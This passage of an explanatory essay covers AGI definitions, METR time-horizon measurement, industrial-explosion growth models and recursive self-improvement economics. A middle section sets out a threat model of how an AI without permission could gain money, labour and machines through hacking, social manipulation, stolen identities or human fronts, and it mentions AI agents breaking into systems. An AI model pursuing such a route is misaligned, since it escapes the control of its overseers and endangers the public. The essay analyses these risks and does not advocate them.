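Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to measure what a general index leaves out. They define AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as a well-educated adult's. To make this testable, they borrowed from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists use to divide human intelligence into separate abilities, and adapted the tests that psychologists give to people. Each of ten abilities counts for 10% of the score:

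- General knowledge: common sense, science, history and culture.
- Reading and writing.
- Mathematics.
- On-the-spot reasoning: solving new problems that knowledge alone won't answer.
- Working memory: keeping information in mind while using it.
- Long-term memory storage: learning new things and keeping them.
- Long-term memory retrieval: recalling stored facts easily and without making things up.
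- Visual processing.
- Auditory processing.
- Speed: doing simple mental tasks quickly.

GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories. Both models are now far behind the current ones, and the project's website had no newer results in August 2026.

Adding up the ten abilities can mislead. A system that was perfect at nine of them but had no long-term memory would score 90% and seem nearly as capable as a person, though somebody who could form no new memories would find it very hard to keep a job.

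Current products still have a version of this problem, because they keep mostly notes from one job to the next. Notes work well for facts, such as the date of a cooling-water pump's last repair. They work less well for skills that are hard to write down, such as recognising the sound the pump makes shortly before its seal fails, which an engineer learns by looking after it for a year. The agent also has to have noted the right things. Today's models do not "adapt to your preferences over months", as the consultancy Forrester puts it in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, or build up shared context as a colleague does.

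Today's assistants also struggle in unfamiliar settings, though the best models do so less. One TheoPhysEval problem was about a four-dimensional spacetime, but the relevant published paper covered five dimensions. Agents running Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, while Astra adapted them correctly. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, tests this skill by changing an assumption or condition in published research, so the model has to identify which arguments no longer hold. The remaining failures on that benchmark include missing arguments, mistakes about the structure of a theory, and algebra errors.

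ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently an agent learns to act in an unfamiliar interactive environment. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Claude Opus 5 easily outperformed other models on the test when it came out in July 2026, but that lead does not show that it learns as quickly as a person.

### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how well models handle longer tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, measured by how long a skilled person needs. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to two hours of the person's time, and the AI might finish or fail in ten minutes.

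METR first pays people with relevant expertise to do the tasks, which mostly involve software. A review of METR's 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describes the method. People earned extra for speed or success, and they failed if they gave up, handed in a wrong answer or ran past eight hours. METR took the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. Then it gave the same tasks to the AI models and fitted a curve to their successes and failures:

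p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the probability that the AI succeeds, t is the time a person needs, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is a logistic function of the logarithm of t. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon.

GPT-5 is a useful example because both of its horizons are public. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, lists a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A value of about 0.81 for b fits both figures, which means that halving the length of a task multiplies the odds of success by about 1.76. The odds are even at 137 minutes, and an 80% chance means odds of four to one. Reaching those odds takes nearly two and a half halvings, from 137 minutes to 25.

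The same curve gives GPT-5 about a 26% chance on a task that takes a person eight hours. For a 99% chance, the task would have to take a person about half a minute, though this extrapolates the curve a long way. The curve is so shallow because human time is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for an AI. If it were a perfect guide, the model would succeed at everything up to some length and fail at everything longer, and all the horizons would be the same. A factory owner deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised should care more about the 80% or 99% horizon than the more widely reported 50% one.

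The 50% time horizon was two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 and 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, reached about 4 hours 49 minutes, according to the LessWrong discussion *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*. In a 2025 paper, METR estimated that the horizon doubled roughly every seven months. More recent estimates are about four months.

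By early 2026 METR was running out of hard tasks. Those in its original suite had mostly taken people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR expanded the suite, but acknowledged in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that few of the tasks could still challenge the newest models. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented results from a new suite, which includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that needs judgement than on coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

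Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. Having two people do each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work, and the essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost at more than a million dollars. A suite with few long tasks gives unreliable results. One commenter in the Opus 4.5 discussion counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range where most of 2025's progress took place.

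ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how errors in the human times would affect METR's results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's reports of steady growth are therefore more reliable than any single figure in hours.

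*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI models to check whether difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes falls in this flat stretch. If it had been slightly less reliable, its horizon might have dropped to a few minutes.

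The most serious doubt is about how well the tasks represent real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google have released on their own staff's use of AI. For the best models on September 1, 2026, the extrapolation gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, while Naam's ratios imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

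Part of that gap comes from comparing the best model anywhere with the models each company was using. For matching models, the benchmark figure is 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. The 26.7-hour figure is also inferred from scores on the Epoch index rather than measured by METR. Employees sometimes ask for things that nobody could do, and these requests count as failures however good the model is. Even so, these problems would have to be very large to explain a factor of 33. Real requests are often vague and depend on things the model hasn't been told, whereas a benchmark task has clear instructions and a known way to check the answer.

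### The definitions applied

| Definition | Do the best public models meet it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | No | People are still better at some intellectual work, such as choosing research problems |
| Bostrom, 2014 | No | The models are far ahead in a few domains, not in virtually all |
| Morris and colleagues, 2023 (general Level 5) | No | They do not beat everyone across a wide range of tasks |
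| October 2025 statement | No | "All humans" and "essentially all" tasks set a very high bar |
| OpenAI's charter (AGI) | No | Most paid work includes physical jobs and long projects |
| Amodei's "powerful AI" | Unclear | They have the tools, but Nobel-level ability in most fields is unproven |
| UK bill | Probably not | No sign that they could defeat the authorities, and nobody can safely test it |
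| US bill, September 3 summary | Arguably yes | They match people across a broad range of tasks |
| US bill, September 23 text | Unclear | It depends on which people, and on what counts as a domain |
| US bill, test of power | Probably not | No sign that they could disempower humanity |
| Executive Order 14434 | Yes | It covers any AI |
| Meta, "personal superintelligence" | Arguably yes | They help individuals, and there is no threshold |
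| Microsoft, "humanist superintelligence" | Unclear | No threshold for ability, and staying within limits is hard to prove |

A few clear gaps between AI and people are enough to justify the four firmest "no" answers at the top. One gap is in office work at Epoch, and another is in AI research, which METR (2026) thought Claude Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate.

Of the human comparisons in these definitions, today's models come closest to meeting "match or exceed," from Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary. If "humans" means ordinary adults, the models probably meet it, since very few adults could solve even one of the TheoPhysEval problems. If it means specialists, the answer depends on whether mathematics, physics calculations and programming are a broad enough range. The models would probably fail the later wording if the comparison is with specialists, because it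 requires AI that "exceeds" humans in "most" domains or tasks.

The British bill limits precursor skills, such as breaking into computer systems, so it could affect current models long before they met its definition. Bogaart and colleagues describe an offline test by Epoch in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, broke into six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each with no human help. It worked from security fixes that had not yet reached users. The same attack did not work on Chrome.

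GLM 5.3 is far behind the best models at physics. It solved 21 of the 50 TheoPhysEval problems with web access, while Astra solved 49. A model can therefore have a skill that worries legislators while being well behind the leading models, and further behind experts, at other tasks. A law that applied only once AI outperformed people in most fields would not cover such a model.

### Whether general intelligence has arrived

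The dispute over AGI is closer than the one over superintelligence. In February 2026, shortly after the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, a forum post called *AGI is Here* argued that the new models could do what its author would have required of AGI in 2018: reason about new problems, make plans and achieve goals. Forrester also says AGI has arrived, because Astra meets a definition the firm had published 13 months earlier. But under that definition, a system only has to be effective within a specific domain and under close supervision, which many people would not call general.

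The best argument that today's assistants count as general is their breadth. A chess program can only play chess, but the same language model can help with a legal contract, prove a theorem and order a pump seal without being retrained between tasks. Before such models existed, "general" mostly meant this breadth, and critics who add a new requirement each time a model meets the old ones could do so indefinitely.

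On the other side, Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?* that employers hire people who are good at the job, so those are the people AI has to match. Even the 2025 update of the paper by Morris and colleagues placed AI at "emerging" AGI on their scale, below "competent", which requires the level of the median skilled adult. Today's models are much stronger than the ones it assessed. Still, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in early 2026 that AGI could arrive in five years, which implies that it had not arrived yet.

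The best reason to think today's assistants don't meet those definitions is that a person can take a job they have never done and be good at it a year later. Current models start each job with the same weights, however many times they have done it before. Starting with more skill partly makes up for this inability to learn from experience, and better notes may help further, but neither is the same as learning the work.

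Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, takes a middle position, calling Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI" (reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). "Jagged" fits the evidence well. If AGI means roughly matching people across most cognitive tasks, the case for calling Fable 5.2 AGI is strong on self-contained tasks whose answers someone can check. It is much weaker on work that lasts for months, where people improve with practice and often have to decide for themselves what to do next.

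## The argument that computer access can lead to money, labour and machines

An AI without a body can still affect the physical world by getting people to act for it. For example, when an AI agent orders a pump seal, a courier delivers it and a mechanic fits it. Some researchers think a far more capable AI could move from purchases like this to laboratories, robots and eventually whole industries. Critics reply that the steps in between depend on people and institutions, however clever the AI is.

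### The steps of the argument

Writers on superintelligence put the argument in different ways, but it usually comes down to six premises:

1. A sufficiently capable AI with a computer and an internet connection can do nearly any job that a person can do remotely.
2. It can earn money from this work or from online trade.
3. Money buys services and human labour, including physical labour.
4. The people it pays can make goods, run experiments and operate machinery on its instructions.
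5. The AI can directly control some of what they make, such as robots and computers.
6. It can use this equipment to make more money and more equipment, so it depends less and less on the people it hired.

If all six are true, an AI's lack of a body is only a temporary limitation. The argument doesn't depend on the AI's motives. A company could direct an obedient AI through all six steps, or an AI could take them to pursue a goal nobody gave it.

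Bostrom's 2014 book supplies the abilities that an AI would need. He calls them "cognitive superpowers", and *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a paper that argues against him, lists all six:

- Intelligence amplification: making itself or other AI systems more intelligent.
- Strategizing: planning towards distant goals.
- Social manipulation: persuading or deceiving people.
- Hacking: breaking into computer systems.
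- Technology research: designing new technologies.
- Economic productivity: doing intellectual work that people will pay for.

The last of these leads directly to premise 2. Hacking and manipulation are shortcuts, since an AI could steal money or persuade someone to give it access. The abilities can also partly substitute for each other, because an AI that earns enough money can hire people to do whatever it does badly.

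*Don't Fear the Reaper* recommends assessing the danger one narrow task at a time, because researchers can specify and measure a narrow task better than "superintelligence". The UK bill takes much the same approach with its precursor skills. But a system might fall short on each separate test and still do a lot of damage by combining its skills.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. In an online supplement, *Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), they assume that neither individuals nor real groups of people could compete with a superintelligence "in any practically important domain". This definition already contains much of the conclusion, since making money and organising labour are surely practically important. A system that fits it could therefore use computer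 access to obtain money, labour and machines, but the definition is not evidence that anyone can build such a system. Yudkowsky and Soares also think that an AI would not have to be that capable to cause human extinction, so the premises need testing for weaker systems too.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes a less extreme system, "powerful AI", that could, among other things, give people directions, order materials and direct experiments. These abilities cover the first four premises, provided that people act on its directions and orders.

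### Earning money and hiring people

The first steps are easy for an AI that works for a company. The company already has a bank account, a legal identity and suppliers who trust it, and it can give the AI a budget.

An AI acting without permission would find it harder to get money, labour and machines. Banks have to check who their customers are, and the law generally doesn't recognise an AI as a person who can own a company or sign a lease. The AI would need a stolen identity, a payment system with weak checks, or someone to act as its front. Liability also helps, because a person who may have to pay for the damage has a reason to ask what the money is for. But fraudsters regularly find people who will sign almost anything for a fee.

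The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face were looking for answers they could use immediately. Turning stolen computer access into a working laboratory would take months of payments, deliveries and contracts, any of which might attract attention.

Competitors limit how much an honest AI could earn. If thousands of firms run the same model, the price of its work will fall towards the cost of running it, so large profits require an ability that rivals lack. Such a lead may be short. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan estimate in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that widely available models are at most a few months behind the most capable ones. A system that kept improving faster than its rivals could stay ahead for longer, which is one reason people who believe that computer access can lead to money, labour and machines usually also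 believe in a software feedback loop.

An AI that took resources by force or fraud would also have to start small. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) uses an economic model in which an agent can take everything that less powerful agents have. In this model, an AI that has to invest in power must first take enough from weak people to develop the power to take from strong ones, whereas stories of AI takeover often start with an AI that can already take from everyone. While the AI was still building power, the strong could stop it if they noticed, though they would have less reason to look if it bought what it needed.

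Money and intelligence may not be enough to direct large numbers of people. Patel (2026), who hosts a podcast about AI, points out in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that if intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel thinks power mostly comes from the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard his government as legitimate, while great physicists usually have no such power. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, rather than one AI to outwit the world.

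This is a good objection to the idea of a lone genius in a data centre, but it is hardly reassuring, because an AI that ran a successful firm would have authority over its staff and the trust of its suppliers. A reader replying to Patel adds that thousands of copies of an AI could combine a physicist's knowledge with a politician's social skill, which people can do only by working together.

Copies of an AI would still have to coordinate. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms, separates the ability to coordinate from competence. It defines an AI as "supercompetent" if it beats every human in every productive domain, and as "supercooperative" if output per member of an AI-only firm grows without limit as the firm gets bigger. If an AI were supercompetent but not supercooperative, a firm could add a million more copies of the best engineer in the world and gain little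 from each. The threshold for "supercooperative" is absolute rather than relative to humans, so an AI could pass it without coordinating better than the best people do. These are definitions within a theory, and they don't settle which kind of AI anyone will build.

### Waiting for the physical world

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei asks how much more an AI could achieve by being smarter, and names five things that limit it:

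- The speed of the outside world. Cells grow and machines run at their own pace.
- The need for data. Where measurements are missing, more thinking may not replace them.
- Intrinsic complexity. Some systems are chaotic, so nobody can predict them far ahead.
- Constraints from humans. Laws, habits and people's unwillingness to change can all stop a good idea.
- Physical laws, which no amount of intelligence can get around.

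The first limit is easy to put into numbers. Suppose engineers need five months to design a longer-lasting pump seal and then run it for 5,000 hours, about seven months, to see how it wears. If an AI does the thinking 100 times as fast, the design takes a day and a half, but the project still takes just over seven months. In general, if thinking takes up a share p of a project and an AI does it s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by

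1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is 5/12 and s is 100, which gives a speed-up of 1.7. Even infinitely fast thinking would hardly improve on that.

A laboratory can shorten the delay by testing a hundred designs side by side, running the seals hot so they wear out faster, or replacing some tests with simulations. Amodei expects AI to find more and more of these workarounds over time, and predicts that it could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. That would be about ten times the normal pace, but still a much smaller speedup than he imagines for the AI's thinking.

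Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise the delays more. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars. The cars also improved by practice, but this took more than two decades because each round of driving had to be safe before the next could be bigger. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits wherever mistakes have serious consequences and simulations are poor, and they doubt that societies will allow experiments on people to expand rapidly.

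The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, disagrees. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, it notes that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. Self-driving cars took decades because their software needed far more data than a teenager does, and future AI may need less. This is a strong reply about learning skills, but it works less well for experiments whose results nobody knows yet. Even a perfect learner has to wait 5,000 hours to see what condition a new seal is in by then.

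### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also object more generally that discussions of superintelligence confuse capability with power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today are biologically much like their distant ancestors but far more powerful, because they have better knowledge and tools. On this view, a capable AI becomes dangerous when it first acquires power and people then lose control of it.

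Most researchers who worry about superintelligence expect AI to gain power anyway, so they concentrate on trying to make sure it will not want to act against people. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop AI from getting that power. Many of the methods they suggest come from ordinary engineering, such as making actions reversible, cutting a system off when it crosses a safety threshold, and giving each system only the access its task requires. With limited access, for example, an agent could spend $200 on a seal but couldn't open the company's bank account.

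They also doubt that AI will get far by manipulating people. They predict that it will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting events such as elections. In their view, existing tests of persuasion don't settle the matter, because subjects lose so little by giving in. In one test, giving in meant losing a £20 bonus, which went to charity.

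The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the most persuasive people so far should mark the limit of persuasion. It also thinks that the boldest users set the pace of adoption. For example, hospitals spent years cautiously buying prediction software, while doctors started asking ChatGPT. It agrees that controls are useful while AI is close to human level, but expects them to fail against much more capable systems. It concedes that robots and factories face more barriers than software.

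The two sides disagree even about how AI is used today. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor, in a September 2025 guide to their views published on the site AI as Normal Technology, cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. Much of the other use in that survey was for tasks such as transcribing notes, so a doctor who "uses AI" may have given it very little power.

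Their main answer to the idea that AI could improve itself past these obstacles, also in their guide, is that many limits on AI's power lie in laws, organisations and other people, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. That is true, but an AI may still be able to influence those limits, just as companies hire lobbyists to change tax law. The AI Futures Project expects AI companies to use superintelligence in a similar way, to influence bureaucracies and cut red tape. The disagreement therefore depends on how well AI could persuade people and gain their trust, and there is little evidence about this for systems much more capable than today's. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

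In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson accepted that AI would change the job market slowly but thought that its uses in hacking and biological weapons justified extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that such action would be costly and hard to enforce, though they granted that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They still think that biological attacks depend on materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how that nobody has written down. Governments can act on each of these, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

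This concession suggests that a malicious AI would be harder to stop early in the chain. Theft by software is fast, and many schools, hospitals and small agencies have poor defences. The later steps involve objects that somebody has to make, sell and deliver, which gives people more chances to refuse. But a refusal only works if the AI can't find another seller. Turning down a suspicious order for an ordinary motor will make little difference, but the few firms that make the most advanced chips could hold up a whole project.

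### Machines that build machines

Premise 6 is the most ambitious. At present, a new factory is of little use without workers, whose numbers can't be increased by manufacturing. If robots could do all the work of building robots, including mining the materials and supplying the power and chips, the supply of human workers would no longer limit production, which could grow the way a population does.

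Researchers at Forethought, a non-profit research group, call this an "industrial explosion". Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar described three stages in a 2025 essay, *The Industrial Explosion*. First, AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Next, robots replace the workers, and the stock of robots and factories doubles about once a year. Finally, machines build things atom by atom and copy themselves in days or weeks. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling and the natural resources that might limit it. Living cells show that very small things can copy themselves quickly, but nobody has built an artificial machine that can do this from raw materials, so the last stage is much more speculative than the other two.

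The doubling time makes an enormous difference. A stock that doubles every T years grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) in t years. Starting from 1,000 robots, ten years of growth would give:

| Doubling time | Growth in ten years | Robots after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1,024-fold | About 1 million |
| 20 months | 64-fold | 64,000 |
| 2 years | 32-fold | 32,000 |
| 5 years | 4-fold | 4,000 |

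*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work. It applies a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to US government tables of what 402 industries buy from each other and the equipment they hold. If the economy reinvested everything it produced, it could double about every year, or in well under two years once the time it takes to build things is included. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce. If a fully automated economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months.

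The estimate uses real data and 2017 production methods, with no new inventions. But it assumes that AI can do all human cognitive work and can use robots to do all other work. Binder thinks current systems are not close to doing all human cognitive work. Growth would also start more slowly than the headline figure, because there are few robots and few of the machine tools that make them. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

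### What sets the doubling time

In a simple model, the growth of a stock of equipment depends on a, the amount of new equipment that a unit of existing equipment could make in a year; s, the share of this output that goes into expansion or replacement; and d, the share of equipment that wears out each year. The stock grows at the rate g = sa − d and doubles every 0.69/g years.

Suppose that a is 0.8, all output goes back into equipment, and a tenth of the stock wears out each year. The growth rate is then 0.7, and the stock doubles in about a year. If the robots are less reliable and half of them wear out each year, the rate falls to 0.3 and the doubling time rises to 2.3 years. After ten years there would be about 20 times as many robots as at the start, instead of a thousand times as many. If people have to do the repairs, the number of repairers would also limit the number of robots.

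Energy, materials and factories mostly affect a. Binder thinks minerals would not stop the growth, because mining is only about 1% of output and could become much more expensive without slowing the rest of the economy by much. Cheap oil would run out, and an economy that used no fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double. Factories matter because equipment produces nothing until there is a building to house it.

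Even an expensive robot could soon save its owner more than it cost. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would save its purchase price in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. A robot that worked at a quarter of a person's speed would take about six months, which most factory owners would still consider an excellent investment.

A few jobs that robots can't do would not stop the growth at first. If people still had to do one task in 20, Binder argues, workers freed from the other 19 could take it on, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This assumes that the freed workers can learn the remaining task. A laid-off lorry driver, for example, would need some years to learn to certify pressure vessels.

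History suggests that reorganising factories takes time as well. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research showing that electricity's benefits hardly appeared in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines. Binder replies that AI able to do any job would arrive more like a wave of skilled workers than a new motor, and that slow adoption would delay the explosion without preventing it. He may be right if the AI can redesign the factories itself, but an AI that still needs people to tell it what to do would be more like the motor.

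People could also refuse to allow a robot industry. Binder doubts that this would last, because a country that banned the robots would fall behind one that welcomed them, and "someone would say yes". Still, a robot industry needs land, mines and connections to the power grid, which are harder to hide than a copied file, so a government that wanted to stop one within its borders could find it.

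## The argument that AI could speed up its own improvement

Many people who expect superintelligence think it will come from AI that does AI research, because a copy of an AI researcher needs only a chip to run on, while a robot industry needs ore, land and years of construction before it can double in size. In recursive self-improvement, AI helps build better AI, which then helps more. If each round also comes faster than the last, the result is an intelligence explosion. Economists have worked out what an explosion would require, but most of their estimates are too uncertain to show whether AI research meets those requirements.

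### Three meanings of "code that improves itself"

An agent can edit its own harness. Suppose an agent that buys pump seals keeps ordering the wrong diameter. It could add an instruction to check the shaft size before paying, or write a small tool that reads sizes off a drawing. The edit takes minutes, a program can test it on old orders, and the owner can undo it. But the model's weights stay the same, so the gains probably stop once the harness makes good use of what the model can already do.

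A model can also help train its successor. It might write the training code, make up practice problems, or design and run experiments. The result is a new set of weights, which usually takes months and a great deal of computing to produce. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that found ways to cut the training time of language models by 1%. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that no single system has to redesign itself for this to work. A thousand AI assistants that each save a different researcher some time would also speed up AI development.

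Finally, a model could change its own weights while in use. This would be the closest to how a person learns a job, but today's assistants mostly can't do it. A model can't find and fix a bad weight the way a programmer fixes a line of code, because its weights are hundreds of billions of unlabelled numbers. It would need a training method that turns each day's experience into small adjustments without spoiling what it has already learned. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI researchers might themselves discover such a method.

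### What Good's argument needs

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good argues that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. He concludes that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

This argument depends on only one of the three kinds of self-improvement, the training of successors. The first machine can stay unchanged. Edits to its harness matter only if they make it better at designing successors, and updating weights during use is just one ability it might give them.

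The word "unquestionably" is too strong. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, then 2.5%, and so on. Each machine would be better than the one before, but none would ever be more than about 21% better than the first. Cunningham and colleagues argue more generally that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if something else, such as computing, limits the cycle.

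The modern argument also starts earlier than Good's, with AI that is useful for research but does not surpass everyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates three claims that are easy to confuse: AI can assist research, better AI assists it more, and the research can become autonomous enough to sustain the cycle. AlphaEvolve supports the first claim but provides little evidence about the third. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets a stricter test for recursive self-improvement. The successor that a system helps to build must be better at making the next improvement, either needing less work for a similar gain or getting a bigger gain from the same resources. The same must then hold for each later generation.

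### A model of accelerating research

Whether the cycle speeds up depends on how quickly AI gets better at research compared with how quickly the research gets harder. Recent work mostly uses a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, which Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies to software. Let S be the level of AI software, meaning the amount of useful work that AI does with a given amount of computing, and let R be research effort. Then:

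growth rate of S = c × R^λ × S^(−β)

Here c is a constant, and the exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra research effort speeds up progress. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling the number of researchers only doubles the pace, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) sets how much harder progress gets as the software improves. If β is 1, each doubling of S halves the growth rate unless research effort increases.

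When people do the research, a company has to keep hiring to maintain the pace. Now suppose AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips. Each time S doubles, the same chips do twice as much research, so R rises in proportion to S. The formula becomes:

growth rate of S = constant × S^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up as the software improves if λ is larger than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. Economists usually express this as the ratio r = λ/β, with a threshold of 1. The ratio is roughly the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of the software takes less time than the one before.

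For example, if β is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months, each later doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. That ratio is about 0.87 if r is 1.2, and about 1.23 if r is 0.7.

| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten (a 1,024-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 6.9 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
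| 0.7 | 14.8 months | 27.6 months | 78 months | 30 years |

When r is 1.2, the time per doubling shrinks so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into 12/(1 − 0.8706), or about 93 months. At that point the formula gives an infinite level of software.

No real process could follow the formula that far. The 60th doubling would have to take about two and a half hours, far less than it takes to train a large model, and the software would by then be a billion billion times as efficient as at the start. Parts of AI software also have known ceilings. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, code that already runs at 50% efficiency can at most be made twice as efficient. As AI approached such limits, r would fall below 1 and the acceleration would end. An r above 1 therefore implies a period of acceleration, but not how capable AI would be at the end of it.

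The value of r alone doesn't determine the speed either. If β is 1, an r of 1.2 requires a λ of 1.2, which means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 93% as long as the last and the theoretical limit rises from 93 months to about 179.

Progress can also be large when r is below 1. In the table, software with an r of 0.7 becomes a thousand times better in 30 years with no additional chips or human researchers.

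### Estimates of r

Fully automated AI research doesn't exist yet, so nobody can measure its r directly. Researchers instead estimate r from how fast software improved in the past and how fast the research effort behind it grew. If progress was steady, r is roughly the rate of software improvement divided by the growth rate of research effort.

Forethought published two estimates of r in 2025. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson put it between 1 and 4, and Davidson and Thomas Houlden chose a central value of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

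Epoch AI's best data come from Stockfish, the chess program. Its developers estimate how much each change improves its play and keep records of their tests, which Epoch AI used to measure research effort. Epoch AI estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Its median estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical software were all above 1, but each relied on a single growth figure for the software and a count of authors for the research effort. Epoch AI estimated an r of only 0.25 for the whole US economy, so software research seems to have unusually high returns.

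Two newer estimates concern language models. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, got a central value of 1.89. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, got 1.07 with a slightly different method, based mainly on the cost of running a finished model rather than the cost of training one. The running cost is more relevant to the argument because it determines how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can run.

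| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Epoch AI | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Language models, mainly running costs | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

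Only one of these ranges lies entirely above 1, and none lies entirely below it.

Tadepalli's calculation shows why the ranges are so wide. AI became about 2.5 times as efficient each year while staff at leading companies grew about 2.4-fold, so r, the ratio of the logarithms, is 1.07. But the figure of 2.5 combines four sources whose estimates differ widely. The highest estimate, 3.2-fold a year, is based on the falling price of answering graduate-level science questions and would make r about 1.4. The lowest is 1.09-fold a year because it counts only improvements that help small models as much as large ones, and it would make r about 0.1.

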